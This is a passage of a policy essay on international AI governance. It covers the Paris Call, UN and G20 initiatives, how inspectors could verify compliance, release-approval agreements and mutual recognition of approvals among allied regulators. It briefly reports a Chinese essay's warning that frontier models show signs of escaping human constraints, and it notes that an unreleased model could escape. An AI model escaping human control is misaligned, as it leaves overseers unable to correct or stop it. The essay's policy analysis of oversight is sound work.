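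A larger group of countries has made broader promises, but it includes fewer of the states that matter most. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

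The Paris Call creates no authority above the state, because the safety standards developers must follow are those that national authorities set or recognise. Its signatories promised to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and to share warnings of serious incidents, with no deadline for reporting an incident. They also recognised the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of discretion. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the document lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s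 Paris Call*.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The nuclear accident treaty shows that a year can be enough to agree on a modest text. But Guterres can't compel any country to negotiate, and the UN body that can impose binding measures is the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

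Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported on the day of the Paris meeting that Britain hoped to make progress through the G20, which it will chair in 2027. Three weeks later Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (British government, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20 has an advantage over the Paris group because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding, so the compact would probably be a set of common principles.

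Chinese officials also appear to be taking the most extreme risks more seriously. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it weakens the argument that an agreement is pointless because Beijing doesn't believe in the danger.

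None of this diplomacy has gone beyond shared testing and the early stages of common standards. Its main value for now may be practical, because if American and Chinese testers agreed on how to measure a model's hacking ability, they could later write a limit that both sides understood the same way.

### Whether anyone could check compliance

Koonin's main argument against limits on AI development is that nobody could verify them. Nuclear inspectors can visit enrichment plants and weigh uranium. Even biological weapons leave some traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences or a campaign to vaccinate a country's own people before an attack. Koonin thinks AI leaves no equivalent evidence, because the theory is public, the chips are on sale, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds. To an outsider, a rented cluster training a model with 70 billion parameters looks the same as one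 forecasting the weather.

That example is probably right, but a model of that size isn't at the frontier. Belfield estimated in 2024 that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce. A site like that would be visible by satellite, and only five to ten companies could afford one. A treaty could therefore cover the largest training runs even if smaller ones escaped it. But if progress came to rely less on huge runs, projects that are harder to detect might match models that once needed an enormous data centre.

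Choussat and Khoja propose a much simpler way to check what happens inside known companies. American and Chinese inspectors would work in each other's leading AI companies, with access to buildings, staff, code, internal messages and records of what every chip was doing. They could look but not change anything. Most AI companies already record their employees' screens and log every experiment, so read-only access to existing systems could give inspectors much of what they needed. They could also use AI to search the records for suspicious work.

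With this access, the inspectors could start with the jobs that used the most computing and find out whether AI was running research on its own. They could also measure how much a model had improved in post-training, and confirm that a data centre meant only for answering customers did nothing else. METR's six staff inside Anthropic have similar access, which shows the idea is practical at a willing company, but they do not work for a rival government.

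To find hidden projects, inspectors would compare the number of chips the world's factories had made with the number at declared sites. They would also check electricity records and satellite images. China would have to let them into its chip factories too, since Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips. Military data centres would be especially sensitive to inspect, but exempting them would leave an obvious place to cheat.

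Choussat and Khoja respond to the problem of secrets by arguing that states can already use hackers, bribed employees and gossip between companies to get most of what inspectors would see. They are probably right that AI companies are poorly protected. But a politician who let Chinese officials read OpenAI's code would struggle to persuade voters that the Chinese had already seen it. Companies would also lose any reason to improve their security.

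If one country refused inspections, Choussat and Khoja think the other could still slow it down by restricting chips, sabotaging suppliers or launching cyberattacks on training runs. This is the least attractive part of their proposal. They warn elsewhere that retaliatory sabotage could lead to a wider conflict, and a cyberattack on a data centre that also served an army would be a dangerous way to enforce an agreement.

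The essay makes a good case that inspectors could detect large violations at known sites with existing methods, but it leaves open whether either government would let them in. Experts outside government also disagree about arms control, as in two other Hoover Institution papers that Koonin describes. Niall Ferguson wants a rapid détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control, while Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and colleagues consider past arms control a poor template and would rather build a defensive coalition.

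Koonin would limit international agreements to narrow uses of AI that do great harm and little good. Examples include designing biological or chemical weapons, attacking the systems that control nuclear weapons, and operating lethal weapons without meaningful human control. The promise Bessent described in Shenzhen fits this approach, but it would be hard to verify. An army can claim that a human approved every strike, and a foreign inspector would have to see its orders and software to check.

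### Whether release approval would be easier to agree on

A slowdown agreement requires inspectors because most of the activity it limits happens in private. An agreement on releases would need much less access, since each country could check the other's most important releases without sending anyone into a laboratory. If a Chinese company published a model's weights, American testers could download them that day and test what the model could do, as they did with GLM-5.2. Chinese testers could open an account with a hosted American service, or ask someone abroad to do it.

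Such an agreement would also require less of each government. Suppose the United States and China each promised to block the release of any model that could break into well-protected systems without human help until their own officials had tested it and warned the other country. Each would apply its own law, and neither could veto the other's decisions. Both would go on building stronger models, so neither would have to give up its position in the race.

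The benefit could still be large. A hold by the United States alone protects the public only until an equal Chinese model appears, perhaps four to seven months later. If H is the length of the American hold, L the Chinese lag and M the time for which China holds back its own equal model, then

protected time = min(H, L + M)

If the United States held a model for a year, a three-month Chinese hold would give software makers 7 to 10 months to repair flaws instead of 4 to 7. This assumes that nobody else publishes an equal model first.

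The agreement would have gaps even though public releases are visible. A government could see that a dangerous model had been released, but nobody could recall the downloaded copies, so it could only punish the country afterwards. It would not see a limited preview for a foreign army or intelligence service, and it could not tell whether the other side's tests had been serious until something went wrong. Koonin doubts that tests before release can work at all, because models have so many uses and change so fast. That is too pessimistic about specific dangers such as hacking, which officials can measure reasonably well, but it is a fair warning about dangers nobody has thought to test for.

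The rules would also burden Chinese companies more than American ones. Roytburg reports that Beijing has been courting other countries with open-source AI. Most leading American companies sell hosted access, and they could comply with many conditions by adding a filter. A Chinese company that publishes weights can't do that, so it might have to keep its best model private. To get Beijing's agreement, Washington might have to offer something in return, most obviously easier access to chips, but it has just made that access harder.

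Even so, countries could agree on release approval more easily than on a slowdown. China already requires official clearance for public AI services at home, so it would be extending a familiar process to exports and new dangers. A slowdown would require foreign inspectors, a record of every advanced chip and agreement on how fast AI development can safely proceed. But release approval would also achieve less, because a model that companies never release could still escape or help to build a more dangerous successor.

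### What a few states could do together

A small group of countries could begin without China. Trager and colleagues suggest this, partly because a working agreement among a few states gives them an alternative if wider talks fail, which can make the wider talks easier. The United States has shown that it will join small groups when their purpose suits it. In November it agreed with eight partners to protect AI technology and supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

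Suppose the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU each passed an authorisation law and agreed to recognise one another's approvals. The regulator in the developer's home country would do the full review, and the others would then have, say, five days to object. If the review took 30 days, the developer could launch across the group after 35 days instead of waiting for the slowest of several full reviews. Smaller countries could rely on the group's reviews instead of competing for the same few experts.

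This saving carries a risk, because one regulator's mistake would clear a model in every member country. Other countries' aviation authorities had relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, but after the second crash many of them grounded it before the FAA did. European officials then insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. An AI agreement should likewise let any member that finds a serious danger pause a model in its own territory, but require that member to show the others its evidence.

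Regulators can also review a product together while each keeps the power to refuse it. In Project Orbis, which began in 2019, the FDA shares its reviews of new cancer drugs with regulators in countries such as Australia and Canada while they review the same applications. Joint review of AI models would catch more mistakes than automatic recognition and would be easier to start while countries' laws still differ.

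The United States would matter most to such a group because the leading hosted models come from American companies. If it stayed out, the others could still agree to ban sales of any model that none of them had cleared. American companies would then have good reason to apply for clearance, but the White House might treat the rule as an attack on them and threaten tariffs. Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU would be in a stronger position together than alone.

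The group could not stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing model weights, but it could offer Chinese companies that sell in member countries the same tests and deadlines as everyone else. A company that wanted customers in London or Tokyo would then have to learn the group's standards, and Chinese regulators might adopt some of them so that their companies would not have to prepare two sets of evidence.
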